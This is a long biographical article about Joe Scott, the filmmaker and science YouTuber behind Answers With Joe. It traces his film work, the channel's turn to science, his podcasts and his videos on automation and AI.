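# Joe Scott, creator of the YouTube channel Answers With Joe

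## From advertising and independent film to YouTube

Joe Scott is an American writer, filmmaker and YouTuber who runs Answers With Joe, a weekly video series on science, technology and the future. The series is named for its early format, in which Scott answered viewers' questions. Its YouTube channel is also called Joe Scott. The channel had 2.3 million subscribers in April 2025, according to *Joe Scott YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) by vidIQ, a company that sells software to video makers.

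Scott has a degree in media arts and first worked in advertising, but he now goes by "science communicator", a term for anyone who explains science to the public, with or without scientific training. Hank Green, a much better-known science YouTuber, has a degree in biochemistry. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Conversation With Hank Green*, Green said that many of his colleagues instead have a degree in something like communication, and that the job is to "be the bridge" between people who understand a subject deeply and people who want an accurate view of it. Scott told Colleen Bement, who runs the website Nerd Alert News, that his series "was never meant to be a science show" and that it moved towards science and futurism, the discussion of how technology may change life in the coming decades, because of viewers' questions.

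### Copywriter and screenwriter

Scott wrote his first screenplay at 15, in a small town outside Wichita Falls, Texas, according to CultureMap Dallas' *Dallas indie filmmaker gets kick in the butt to revive second feature*. That January 2014 profile is the fullest account of his working life before the channel grew. He went on to the University of North Texas, whose magazine, The North Texan, lists him as a 1998 media arts graduate. The Dallas Observer's *New Chick Flick for Guys, Serendipity Moon, to Begin Filming in Dallas* lists his department as radio, television and film, evidently the same department under an older name. He settled in Dallas around 2000.

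Scott earned his living as an advertising copywriter at The Dallas Morning News. He worked there for twelve years, according to Segev's *The Journey to 470,000 YouTube Subscribers*, the notes to a podcast interview with Scott. No profile gives the dates, but CultureMap Dallas reports that he held the job through the decade after 2004, which would account for most of the twelve years.

CultureMap Dallas described the work as advertising campaigns for clients, blog posts and some videos for the newspaper. A biography on the podcast site Podbean calls Scott a "copywriter by day and screenwriter by night", which is about right. The videos were part of a writing job, and no profile mentions other paid video work from these years, so they hardly amount to a career in video production.

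### *Ocean Front Property*

Scott directed one feature film in this period, *Ocean Front Property*, a comedy that he also wrote, produced and starred in. His model was Edward Burns, an actor who broke through in 1995 with *The Brothers McMullen*, a low-budget independent film that Burns wrote and directed. "I was trying to have my Ed Burns moment," Scott told CultureMap Dallas, adding that he had wanted a big producer to contact him right away.

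He shot the film in Galveston, Texas. He plays Rick, whose fiancée, Valerie, left him a month before their wedding and married another man, Pierre, on the planned date. A year later, Valerie's family lends Rick and some friends a beach house. Somebody has mixed up the dates, and Valerie and Pierre arrive to stay there too.

Patterson (2005) liked most of this in *Ocean Front Property*, a review for the website Film Threat. Patterson called Scott "both hilarious and fearless" and admired how the script turned a small, bitter man into someone a viewer would want to buy a drink. Patterson singled out a scene in which Pierre, walking on the beach, gives Rick tips on attracting women. The scene is funny until Rick observes that Valerie remakes herself to suit whichever man she is with, and then it suddenly becomes devastating.

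Patterson disliked the scenes in which a girl named Lucy offers Rick wisdom about life and Rick marvels at how clever she is. Because Scott had written both parts, the scenes came across as "the writer talking to himself". By this judgment, Scott wrote jokes well but was less assured when he had a lesson to pass on.

Scott released the film through festivals, sending it to them as zip files, according to The North Texan. He told the Dallas Observer that it "did all right" and won more than a dozen awards. CultureMap Dallas put the number at "several", and neither publication named any of them. None of the accounts mentions a distributor or a run in cinemas.

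According to Podbean, Scott made the film in 2005, but CultureMap Dallas calls it his 2004 debut and puts its festival run in that year. An earlier article, Dallas Observer's *Local Filmmaker Joe Scott Hopes To Spotlight The Dallas Music Scene*, also gives 2004 as the release year. The 2004 date is more likely because Patterson's review appeared on 1 March 2005, and Scott would have had only two months that year to shoot a feature, edit it and get it to a critic. The film may well have kept playing at festivals into 2005, which would explain the later date.

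Scott did not become a star, but other filmmakers and producers noticed his writing. Over the next ten years, he adapted, polished or wrote scripts for them outside his hours at the newspaper. CultureMap Dallas mentions an adaptation of a thriller set in the Middle East, a Second World War story aboard an aircraft carrier, and a true story about a popular 1960s band. It gives no titles, so it is unclear which were produced. Segev credits him as a screenwriter on multiple independent films, also without naming any.

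### Money, permission and late nights

Scott has explained more than once why he turned to YouTube, starting with the difficulty of getting a film made. He told Bement that a filmmaker has to "raise tons of money" and get through "an endless series of catch-22s", with no guarantee of success. Local coverage from 2010 supports his account, describing him in the middle of one of those catch-22s.

By about the end of 2009, Scott had finished a script called *The Debut*. Its hero plans to propose to his girlfriend at his best friend's first big concert, but the friend disappears, and the hero has to search the bars and clubs of Dallas with his girlfriend's ex. Scott wanted real Dallas bands and venues on screen throughout. In autumn 2010, his production company, Night & Day Films, tried to raise $5,000 on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site that pays out only if a campaign reaches its target.

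The $5,000 would pay to set up a limited liability company and for other legal work, so that the production could accept money from investors. With less than a week left, the project had still been more than $1,000 short. The Dallas music blog Ghost of Blind Lemon reprinted the appeal two days before the deadline, in *Joe Scott's "Debut"* (2010). A $10 pledge bought a poster and a download of the finished film, and $1,000 bought a credit as associate producer. Scott had also added an iPad for whoever pledged the most in the last ten days.

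The campaign met its goal, raising over $6,000. The Dallas Observer then reported that Scott was raising money again, on the rival site IndieGoGo, this time to sign bands and commission artwork that might attract a crew and investors to cover the rest of the budget. After a month and a half of fundraising, he still needed those investors, and no actors had signed on. The film seems to have gone no further. In January 2014, CultureMap Dallas credited him with one finished feature and a second under way, but the second was a different film.

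That was *Serendipity Moon*, a romantic comedy about a heartbroken romantic and his womanising roommate. Scott had written the first version about fifteen years earlier and planned to make it after *Ocean Front Property*, but the plans fell through. By 2014 he had a cast and an Indiegogo page, and hoped to start shooting within a few months. "It's all kind of in flex and very fluid," he told the Dallas Observer. Like *The Debut*, it was probably never finished. The Podbean biography, written a few years later, mentions only *Ocean Front Property* among his films, and Scott told Bement that he would still like to do more filmmaking some day.

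Comedy was cheaper, but it took up his nights. Scott had tried stand-up, and he told Bement that a beginner has to turn up at open-mic nights several times a week for at least a year before getting any real bookings. Beginners also go on last, at about one in the morning, when the only people left are other comedians who have already heard the jokes. Scott had to be at work the next day. He got further with improvisation. He was in one of the first groups to take classes at Dallas Comedy House, a local club, where he found several of the cast of *Serendipity Moon*.

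YouTube let him do "a little bit of both". He could write and perform material, release it regularly and find out quickly whether anyone liked it. He told The North Texan that it let him put creative work in front of people without raising money or jumping through "all the hoops you have to with movies".

### From promotional vlogs to every Monday

Scott's move to YouTube was less deliberate than this suggests. He opened his account on 13 October 2006, four years before the *Debut* campaign. The North Texan reports that he began with vlogs, videos in which a person talks to the camera, to promote the film *Ocean Front Property*. He found that he liked making them. The account's user name, jnightandday, resembles the name of his production company.

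For years, Scott posted videos irregularly. The counts below are from TheTVDB's *Answers with Joe* (2023), an entry in a user-written database of television and web series.

| Year | Videos | Months from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6 | October to December |
| 2007 | 5 | January to February |
| 2008 | 0 | |
| 2009 | 1 | December |
| 2010 | 5 | March to November |
| 2011 | 7 | January to November |
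| 2012 | 27 | May to December |
| 2013 | 17 | February to December |
| 2014 | 18 | January to December |

That is 86 videos in a little over eight years, with a gap of almost three years after February 2007. A user compiled the list in 2023, so it probably leaves out videos Scott had already taken down, and the true numbers may be higher. The pattern fits what he told Bement, that he would post for a while, get frustrated and quit, and that "this happened a few times". He compared posting a video on a new channel to "a drop of water landing in the Pacific Ocean", because a new channel has almost no way of getting its videos seen.

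The question-and-answer format began on Facebook, where Scott asked friends for questions to use in funny videos. According to Segev, the early videos were entirely comedy, and each covered seven or eight questions. Their inspiration was Ze Frank, who had made a fast-talking comic web show in YouTube's first years.

CultureMap Dallas reported that Scott started one version of the format, "Ask Joe", because he believed independent filmmakers would have to reach their audience through several media at once. "You have to build a brand around yourself," he said. He later dropped the series. The videos took long hours to make, and too few people watched them. The profile does not date the series, but it may have been among the 27 videos from 2012.

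Scott returned to making videos because of a Facebook competition, which led him to pitch the idea of the web series to an entrepreneur, and a later comment from a stranger who said he missed the videos. Scott called the comment pivotal. "Maybe it's not the millions that I wanted, but it's a start," he said. He said he had been so focused on the numbers that he had forgotten there were people behind them.

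Scott said that at the beginning of 2014, while raising money for *Serendipity Moon*, when he was still talking about the web series as a way to find an audience for his films. He later described YouTube to Bement as an alternative to film and stand-up, one that "scratched all those itches". Both accounts can be true, as the videos seem to have begun as advertising for the films and to have gradually replaced them when the films failed to get made.

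Scott broke his cycle of starting and quitting by deciding to post a video every Monday, even if it was only a quick "check-in shot" filmed on a phone. The channel's description promises new videos every Monday "unless I screw up". He credits the schedule with building his audience and changing how he worked, since he had a full-time job and couldn't spend long on a weekly video. He set up a small studio in his office where he could record straight onto his computer, and kept removing whatever slowed him down, as long as he was still happy with the result. In The North Texan, he advised beginners to start, keep going, and accept that "you're going to suck at first".

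It is less clear when Scott's rule of posting weekly took hold. He told Bement that he had been posting weekly for about a year when he made the video that changed the channel, a 2015 piece on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found any sign of alien civilisations). But TheTVDB lists only 18 videos for 2014, none for the first four months of 2015, and 15 for the rest of that year. It lists 48 for 2016, the first year with close to one a week. Scott may have deleted some of the phone clips since, or he may remember the rule as stricter than it was.

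## How Answers With Joe became a science channel

Scott's 2015 video on the Fermi paradox began as an answer to a viewer's question about aliens. He had just read an article on the paradox and built his answer around it. Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, so intelligent life has had plenty of places to arise and time to spread or send signals. The paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that nobody has found any sign of it.

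The Fermi paradox suits a short video because it takes a minute to explain and has many proposed solutions but no accepted one. *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat*, an episode from the YouTube channel Science and Futurism With Isaac Arthur, goes through twelve.

Scott told Bement that YouTube's recommendation algorithm favored the video "for some reason." The video brought in a lot of new subscribers, who sent him questions that he turned into more videos. Their questions leaned towards science and futurism, because those subjects had attracted them to the channel. He liked the subjects and the new videos did well, so he kept going, which is how he says he became a science communicator.

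The channel's move to science probably began by accident, but a single hit could redirect the whole channel only because viewers supplied the subjects. Scott's new viewers could ask for more of what they liked, whereas on a channel with a fixed theme, people who came for aliens might have left when the next video was about something else.

Scott gave a different account in his interview with Segev, whose notes do not mention the Fermi video. He said he noticed that real answers drew more engagement than jokes, so he began answering one question per video instead of seven or eight, then made more of whatever was working.

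The two accounts fit together fairly well. A video about one famous puzzle is easier to recommend than one that jumps between eight questions, because it can go to everybody who has watched something similar. If Scott had already cut down to one question per video by 2015, that may be part of the "some reason" he couldn't identify. But Segev's notes don't date the change, and it may have come after the Fermi video.

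The early science videos covered the Fermi paradox along with some unusual topics. In an undated podcast on Podbean, Scott discussed the paradox alongside the double-slit experiment, a classic demonstration in quantum physics; simulation theory, the idea that we live inside a computer program; and the Global Consciousness Project, which looked for traces of collective human attention in the output of random number generators. Most scientists would not consider that project science. Scott's new audience seems to have wanted strange ideas at least as much as established physics.

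Scott returned to the subject of aliens several times. Answers With Joe's *The Fermi Paradox, Cyborgs, and Artificial Intelligence* announced an interview with Isaac Arthur, whose channel covers subjects like space colonies and farming black holes. In March 2018 Scott interviewed Doug Vakoch, the founder of METI, an organisation that wants to send messages to extraterrestrial civilisations. According to Play Podcasts' episode notes for *Conversations With Joe*, Vakoch explained why people should try to make contact and answered some of METI's critics.

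### What an episode is like

A typical episode gives a serious answer to a question that sounds like a joke. In "What Would Happen If You Fell Into Jupiter?", Scott asks whether a person falling into the planet would hit anything. In his notes on Play Podcasts, he writes that the fall would be fatal and describes the planet's layers. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen, with some helium, under clouds of ammonia ice, ammonium sulphide and water vapour. Further down, pressure forces the hydrogen into a supercritical state, in which gas and liquid are no longer distinct, and then into a metallic form that conducts electricity and generates the planet's magnetic field.

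In the same notes, Scott calls supercritical hydrogen "neither gas nor water", where he must have meant "liquid". The slip doesn't harm the explanation, but a physicist would have been less likely to make it.

His most popular video in 2019, "How Long Does a Severed Head Remain Conscious?", followed the same pattern. The question came from a viewer, according to The North Texan's *So, you found my channel!*. Other viewers sent in practical how-to questions or asked for the meaning of life. The severed head question makes a better title than either because it is gruesome and a little silly but still has a real answer in physiology.

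Scott kept comedy in the show. One April Fools' Day, he let his dog Zoe host it as "Answers With Zoe". He told Bement that he admires the physicist Richard Feynman for being willing to mix science and fun. Scott's work is hard to categorize, and vidIQ puts the channel under "Lifestyle" while Play Podcasts lists his podcast as comedy.

The channel aims, according to its description, to "deconstruct" viewers' questions "to find the interestingness", which leaves plenty of room for digression. When Scott interviewed Tim Dodd, who runs the spaceflight channel Everyday Astronaut, for a video about the Falcon Heavy rocket, they ended up talking about their childhood inspirations, internet trolls and people who believe the Earth is flat. Scott released the whole conversation as a podcast episode. He also told Bement that while researching one video, he often comes across something he had never heard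 of that could make another.

Scott still uses the old format of many short answers in occasional "lightning rounds". He recorded one in late 2017 to celebrate five million views, taking questions from all his social media accounts. Another, in November 2021, opened with a question about whether Tesla's self-driving software would kill people.

### Choosing the questions

At first Scott talked about "pretty much anything", because he answered whatever people asked. After the Fermi video he limited himself to the more scientific questions. As the audience grew, he could choose the most requested subjects, and eventually somebody had already suggested almost any topic he wanted to cover.

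Two of Scott's 2018 videos came from repeated requests. Scott wrote that people had asked him "more times than I could count" about thorium reactors, especially a design that dissolves thorium fuel in liquid fluoride salts, and that he had found a lot of conflicting information about them. His video explained how nuclear energy works and what makes thorium different, but he told viewers "You be the judge" on whether it was better. The second video was about the small-rocket company Rocket Lab. Scott interviewed its chief executive, Peter Beck, about the company and the engineering problems of reaching space.

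By the time he spoke to Bement, Scott was getting about 20 suggestions a day through comments, emails and social media. He said choosing among them was "mostly a gut thing", though he considered which kinds of video he knew from experience got a lot of views. He also made room for subjects that interested him but might not do well, because he didn't want to end up covering things he had no interest in. He also considered whether he had a particular take on the topic, since he saw no point in repeating what other people, "usually much smarter than me", had already covered.

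Scott gets 20 suggestions a day, so he has many to choose from, and he picks subjects mostly by his own taste and his sense of what will get views. He has far more control over the subjects than he had in 2015.

The result is a wide spread. PodM8, a podcast directory, lists the audio versions of his videos from autumn 2021, when he released one on each of seven Mondays in a row:

| Monday | Title |
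|---|---|
| 20 September | Historical Figures That May Not Have Existed |
| 27 September | How We Could Move Heavy Industry To Space |
| 4 October | Oxygen Is Killing You |
| 11 October | Victorian Medicine Was Completely Insane |
| 18 October | This Battery Could Give A Car 1500 Miles Of Range - But There's A Catch |
| 25 October | Forget Yellowstone - These EIGHT Supervolcanoes Could Destroy The World |
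| 1 November | Will Tesla's FSD Rollout Kill People? (And Other Questions) |

Two more came out on Thursdays in the same weeks, an editorial on why people should go to space and a piece on people who cannot picture things in their minds. At least two of the nine are closer to history than science, so "science channel" is a loose description.

Scott could not say how long a video takes him because, he said, some "just write themselves" and others are "like pulling teeth". He now has a small team and no longer does all the research himself.

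The videos have also become longer. Most of the episodes he released as audio in September 2017 ran 7 to 17 minutes. By April 2025, vidIQ listed an average length of 30 minutes and a rate of one video every two weeks. The channel's description still promised one every Monday, so Scott had either chosen to make fewer, longer videos or was missing his schedule about every other week.

### The audience

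| Date | Subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, before February 2018 | nearly 75,000 | Podbean |
| February 2018 | 100,000 | Segev |
| Probably 2019 | 470,000 | Segev |
| Autumn 2019 | over 500,000 | The North Texan |
| April 2025 | 2.3 million | vidIQ |

The Fermi video gave the channel its direction in 2015, but most of the audience arrived years later. Scott took more than eleven years from opening his account to reach 100,000 subscribers, and less than two more to pass half a million. Views grew even faster. If the five million views he celebrated in late 2017 were the channel's total, about 99% of its 443 million views by April 2025 came after that.

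YouTube also picked Answers With Joe for NextUp, a programme for promising channels. Segev gives no date for this, so it is hard to tell whether the programme helped the channel grow or YouTube chose the channel because it was already growing.

Scott told The North Texan, "It's funny how quickly you get used to the numbers." He said that talking to half a million people felt like sitting in an empty room and talking to a camera while his dog whined to be let out.

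Growth had slowed by 2025. The channel averaged roughly 27,000 new subscribers a month between autumn 2019 and April 2025, but gained only about 10,000 in the last thirty days of that period. By then it had 905 videos. A video every Monday since the start of 2015 would account for fewer than 550, so the total must include many extras like the Thursday pieces.

Older videos appear to bring in much of the traffic, as a question about Jupiter or a severed head doesn't go out of date the way news does. According to vidIQ, the channel had about 209,000 views on April 1, 2025, and 307,000 on April 17, probably just after new releases. On most days in between, it had around 100,000, and many of those views must have gone to older videos.

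Scott most likely began working on the channel full time in 2018 or 2019, when its subscriber count jumped, but the exact date is unclear. When he had nearly 75,000 subscribers, he was also managing YouTube channels for businesses and selling an oral health product he had invented, according to Podbean. By June 2022, he had given up office work and was living off YouTube, according to his notes on Play Podcasts.

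### Interviews, Nebula and a return to film

Scott also has a second YouTube channel for additional material, and from 2017 to 2023 he published a podcast, *Conversations With Joe*. Apple Podcasts lists 141 episodes. Early on, he released at least one episode every weekday from 6 to 28 September 2017, and nearly all of them were soundtracks of videos he had already made rather than conversations.

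Interviews gradually took up more of the podcast feed. Some grew out of Scott's videos, as with Beck and Dodd, and another grew out of comments he had received about climate change. In April 2018 he read some of the most common ones to John Cook, founder of the website Skeptical Science, and Cook responded. According to PodM8, Scott then released only three episodes between mid-June 2018 and the end of July 2020. The guests were the novelist Andy Weir, whose book *The Martian* Scott has named as a favourite; the science writer David Quammen, on pandemics; and Dr. Becky, on the age of the universe.

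Scott relaunched it in November 2021 as a numbered series of long interviews. TheTVDB's *Conversations With Joe* (2023) lists 26, the last in May 2023. Most ran more than an hour, several times the length of his early videos. Some guests were specialists, such as Moriba Jah, who tracks space debris, and Derek Abbott, who helped identify a man found dead on an Australian beach in 1948.

Many of the other guests were also science communicators, including Hank Green, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, and Trace Dominguez, whom Scott credits with inspiring him to enter the field. Another was Brian Cox, the British physicist and broadcaster, whom Scott had described to Bement as one of the great science communicators. Scott and Amy Shira Teitel, a historian of spaceflight, discussed the danger of being pigeonholed as an online creator. The subject was relevant to Scott because one video about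 aliens had determined what his own audience expected of him.

Scott has released some of his more ambitious work on Nebula, a subscription streaming service for independent video makers. It launched in 2019, according to Nebula, and its creators own and run it. Subscribers see no advertisements and get some videos early. Nebula's *The best way to watch and support Joe Scott* lists two of his projects, including *Joe Scott Presents: Mysteries of the Human Body*, a series about baffling diseases, historical epidemics and human oddities, which are subjects similar to that of his severed-head video.

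The other is a feature documentary, *Oldest and Newest Places on Earth*, which its IMDb synopsis describes as "a documentary about rocks that will give you an existential crisis". It too starts from a simple question, whether a person can travel to the oldest and the newest places on the planet. Scott traveled 10,000 miles to try it and used the trip to tell the story of four billion years of geology. The geologist Jesse Reimink appears with him.

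The film probably first appeared on Nebula in December 2024, although film databases date it to 2025. TView's *Oldest and Newest Places on Earth* gives a release date of 12 December 2025 and a running time of 101 minutes. The later date may refer to a wider release, because Follow the Credits' *Oldest and Newest Places on Earth* also lists the film on Prime Video, Apple TV and disc.

Scott's film about science seems to be the first feature he has finished since *Ocean Front Property*, some twenty years earlier. In 2014 he wanted a web series to find an audience for his films. The series had more than two million subscribers by the time he had a film to show.

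## AI and the future of technology in Scott's work

From about 2018 to 2021, Scott had a second weekly show, a technology news podcast called *Our Ludicrous Future*. He made it with Tim Dodd of Everyday Astronaut and Ben Sullins, who ran Teslanomics, a YouTube channel about the carmaker Tesla. The hosts discussed AI mostly in relation to cars and robots. Scott covered AI more directly in a handful of short videos in 2017 and a much longer one in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

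### *Our Ludicrous Future*

Scott had interviewed both of his co-hosts before they worked together. According to Play Podcasts, he talked to Sullins in July 2017, the week Tesla launched its Model 3, and again in May 2018, after driving Sullins's Model 3 in Palm Springs. The Falcon Heavy interview with Dodd came between those two interviews. The podcast probably began in 2018, since 129 weekly episodes take about two and a half years.

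In *Our Ludicrous Future*, hosts Scott, Dodd and Sullins said they had an "obsession with how wild our future is going to be" because technology was moving so fast. Each week they offered listeners the latest news from SpaceX, Tesla, The Boring Company and Neuralink, which make rockets, electric cars, tunnels and brain implants. Elon Musk founded or runs all four companies, so the show's idea of the future largely reflected his.

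Scott and his colleagues named SpaceX, Tesla or one of their products in the titles of fifteen of the last sixteen numbered episodes. The exception, in February 2021, was about NASA's new Mars rover, a way of storing heat and a rocket from Blue Origin, a SpaceX rival. None of the sixteen titles contains "AI".

Still, the hosts talked a good deal about machines that act on their own. In the episode of 10 April 2021, they spent almost seventeen minutes on how Tesla's cars monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and twelve on a monkey playing the video game Pong. Neuralink had put electrodes in the monkey's brain and recorded its signals while it moved a joystick. Software learned which signals went with which movements, and the monkey could then play with the joystick unplugged. The episode also included "#whydonttheyjust", a regular feature that sounds similar to Scott's question-and-answer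 format.

The hosts were enthusiastic about technology but questioned some of its promises. They called a March 2021 episode of *Our Ludicrous Future* "Tesla Overpromised on FSD". FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's name for software that could steer and brake but still needed a driver ready to take over. The episode notes list about eleven minutes on the subject, under the heading "Tesla FSD won't drive autonomously". Two weeks later the hosts discussed Lyft and Hyundai's plan for a fleet of driverless taxis, and a Boston Dynamics robot that, according to a joke in the notes, "could replace us all". Because three people were talking, a title or joke can't be attributed to Scott in particular.

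He also had a small financial interest in Tesla. His video descriptions in 2023 included a referral link that gave "discounts and perks" to people buying a Tesla or solar panels. Such links are common on YouTube, and he displayed this one openly, but it is relevant to his comments about Tesla.

The podcast ended on 13 May 2021 with episode 129, "Our Ludicrous Finale", released nearly five weeks after the previous episode. The hosts talked about a successful landing of SpaceX's Starship, a working jetpack and the last tests of the James Webb telescope before its launch. They also explained why they were stopping, but the notes do not include the reason.

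They got back together in April, May, June and December 2022. They covered much the same subjects, including Starship delays, solid-state batteries and Rocket Lab's attempt to catch a falling rocket with a helicopter. The big news in December was that Dodd had won a seat on dearMoon, a private flight around the Moon on Starship. The Japanese billionaire paying for the trip cancelled it in 2024. The hosts also covered a fusion breakthrough and Musk's purchase of Twitter. ChatGPT had come out two weeks earlier, and they may have discussed it under "lots more", but the listed topics don't mention it.

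### Who pays

Scott has reservations about settling Mars, the destination Musk built SpaceX to reach. He told Bement that people could settle the planet now "if we really wanted to", but that a settlement that couldn't pay for itself would always be a "money pit" that a government or company could drop as soon as money got tight. Finding a valuable resource there that is scarce on Earth might change that, but he did not know what it would be.

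He would probably not go himself. The trip would take more than two years, and he compared it to sailing on the Mayflower because it would mean uprooting his life and perhaps permanently damaging his health. He would happily visit the Moon if it were reasonably safe, partly for the view of Earth.

This is a useful way to judge a technology because it separates whether engineers can build it from whether anyone has a reason to keep paying for it, two questions that enthusiasts tend to confuse. Scott thinks the Moon needs an economic reason too, and in an August 2021 video he thought mining could provide one. "There's gold in them there craters," he wrote in his notes on Play Podcasts.

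Scott asked similar questions about sun shades, giant screens in space that would cool the Earth by blocking some sunlight. In 2020 he wrote that people casually mentioned them as a last resort against climate change, but that he had never seen a realistic account of how big they would have to be or what they would cost. He titled the video "Sun Shades Won't Save Us From Climate Change".

Scott assessed the Boring Company in a similar way in 2017. Musk argued that people in cities live and work in tall buildings but all travel on a flat road network, so cities should add many layers of tunnels. Scott thought tunnels under the busiest roads could make a real difference. But he pointed out that underground railways were an old idea, that they suited New York better than spread-out cities like Los Angeles or Dallas, and that digging could run into gas, unstable rock and unknown faults. He also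 joked that, given the paperwork, the Los Angeles tunnels would never be finished.

### Automation and jobs

Scott's main argument in the Answers With Joe video *The Dark Side Of The Singularity*, released in spring 2017, is that plenty of companies would save money by replacing their staff with AI. That gives them a financial reason to pursue AI that they lack for Mars, where nobody has found a way to make money. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually AI that improves itself, advances too quickly for people to follow. Scott said he talked about it a lot and that it was "a lot of fun", but this time he wanted to talk about who would lose their jobs on the way.

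Scott began with horses, which people had relied on for thousands of years until, he said, cars replaced them in thirteen years. The video's alternative title, "How To Not Be A Horse", compares workers to those horses. The comparison challenges the usual reassurance that people who lose one kind of job to automation move to another, because horses had no other work to move to.

Scott added that machines can work day and night without breaks or wages, so the coal miners whom politicians were promising to help were only one of hundreds of groups whose jobs were at risk. He spent the most time on drivers. Tesla was about to sell a car with the hardware for self-driving, though perhaps not the software. Nissan had a prototype, and Cadillac had paid for a laser-scanned map of every highway in the United States. He thought ride-hailing companies had the strongest motive to replace drivers. "Imagine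 how much they could make if they didn't have to pay their drivers," he said of Uber.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but several of the numbers are not:

- Scott said that transport accounted for a quarter of American jobs. Even broad counts put it at under a tenth.
- He said that Uber had made more than $2 billion the year before. It had an operating loss of about $3 billion in 2016.
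- He cited a BBC report that 30% of jobs would disappear within ten years. This was probably the BBC's story on an estimate by the accountants PwC, which was that up to 30% of British jobs were at high risk from automation by the early 2030s. A job at risk is a weaker thing than a job gone.

Scott also repeated a prediction by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that owning a car would be outdated in ten years. That period ends in a few months, and car ownership is plainly not outdated. Scott was right that companies would keep spending on driverless cars, but the timetable he repeated was much too fast.

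Scott took no position on whether automation was good or bad. "You can be for automation or against it," he told viewers, but it was happening and people needed to be ready. He called a basic income, a flat payment to everyone in a society, "an interesting idea" that some places were testing, but did not elaborate. Two weeks after releasing the audio version, he released a seven-minute follow-up, "How To Survive The Future", on how people could prepare. That September he interviewed Jason Croft, an advocate for start-ups, about using new technology "instead of being steamrolled by" it. Scott's answers in 2017 were mostly about what individuals could do, and much less about laws or governments.

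Other videos from that year were more optimistic. In his notes for one about the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, Scott wrote that Kurzweil's predictions had "an 86% success rate", but did not mention that Kurzweil had graded them himself. Another video was about the Matryoshka brain, a hypothetical computer built in nested shells around the Sun to use all of its energy.

A third video, on the end of Moore's law, can now be read as a forecast of what would drive the next stage of computing. Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. The doubling was slowing because chips ran hot and electrons leaked through parts only a few atoms thick. Scott listed seven possible replacements, from graphene to DNA. The chatbots that arrived five years later ran on enormous numbers of ordinary silicon chips. Of the seven, three-dimensional chips came closest to what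 happened, since AI processors use stacked memory chips.

Scott returned to AI occasionally over the next few years. In March 2022 he interviewed James Mault, a surgeon whose company combines small wearable sensors with AI so that doctors can follow patients at home. Scott wrote that this and other technologies were bringing "an age of actual health care and not the sick care we have now". He had never been this positive about driverless taxis, perhaps because Mault's technology did not involve job losses.

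He had also come across AI-made media before most people could make any. In October 2017 he and Greg Porter, an architect who builds his own 3D printers, discussed designers combining their creativity with AI. In August 2021, in the notes to a video about the Apollo programme, he linked to *In Event of Moon Disaster*, a film that uses a deepfake, or computer-made imitation, of President Nixon to show him announcing that the Apollo 11 astronauts have died. Nixon's staff had written the speech in 1969 in case he needed it.

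### The AI video of May 2023

*Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us?* (Scott, 2023) tries to cover the whole subject of AI. Scott wrote in the description that AI news was breaking "every other day" and that there was "no end to the hot takes". He said he had covered the topic as best he could and that it "almost broke" him.

He also wrote that chatbots and image generators had "irrevocably changed" the landscape, "especially for content creation". In 2017 he had worried mainly about miners, factory workers and drivers, but these tools were doing the kinds of work he had done himself as a copywriter and then as a video maker.

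The chapter list shows how he divided the time.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI's Second-Tower Moment | 0:00 | 3:48 |
| Tangent Cam | 3:48 | 1:31 |
| Three Levels of AI | 5:19 | 4:27 |
| Generative AI | 9:46 | 2:34 |
| How LLMs Work | 12:20 | 6:50 |
| Alpaca | 19:10 | 2:14 |
| Nebula Extra | 21:24 | 2:54 |
| Immediate Threats | 24:18 | |

About sixteen of the video's first twenty-four minutes explain what AI is and how it works. If the video was half an hour long, as one viewer said, the threats got about five minutes, and a sponsor probably took up some of that time.

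The opening title almost certainly refers to the attacks of 11 September 2001, a grim comparison for a technology that Scott had often treated as fun. Many people assumed that the first plane had hit the World Trade Center by accident, until the second hit the other tower. Applied to AI, the comparison would mean a moment when people stop seeing separate curiosities and realise that something large is under way.

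Scott's description does not name his three levels. The best-known three-level scheme comes from Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), part of a popular series of essays. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning a driving route. General AI would be at least as capable as a human at everything, and superintelligence would be far smarter than any human at everything. Wait But Why warned that superintelligence might follow general AI very quickly. ChatGPT already fit this scheme poorly in 2023, because it only continued text, but people could use it to write essays, translate and program.

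The next chapter covers generative AI, which produces new text, pictures, sound or video. Older systems mostly sorted or scored existing material, for example by deciding whether an email was spam. Scott's description mentions the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. Most image generators learn by removing random speckle that their developers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, they start with only speckle and remove it step by step until the picture matches the user's description.

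Scott also linked to *Did We Just Change Animation Forever?*, in which the effects studio Corridor Digital showed how it had made a short cartoon by filming real actors and having an image generator redraw the footage. Scott had spent years failing to raise the money for a second feature, so a cheap way to make an animated film must have been hard for him to ignore, whatever he thought of it.

The longest chapter, at nearly seven minutes, was on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. The training program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and slightly adjusts the model's billions of numbers to make that token more likely next time. After many repetitions over a large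 share of the text on the internet, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these improve its predictions.

The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. At this stage it might follow a question with five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Chatbots are known to make false statements, which can happen because a likely piece of text can be false. In the same week as Scott's video, a New York lawyer was in trouble for filing a court document that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

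The leading AI models of late 2026 can work on their own as agents, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are still built on next-token prediction, so Scott's longest chapter has probably aged better than his account of what the tools could do.

The video gave a two-minute chapter to Alpaca, a language model that researchers at Stanford University released in March 2023. They spent less than $600 training a small model from Meta, the owner of Facebook, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers from one of OpenAI's models. On simple tasks Alpaca behaved rather like the OpenAI model, but it made plenty of mistakes, and Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline. Two minutes is a lot for one small model in a video this broad, but Alpaca raised a question that the famous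 chatbots did not, which was whether big companies could control who had a chatbot if a few researchers could copy much of its behaviour at so low a cost.

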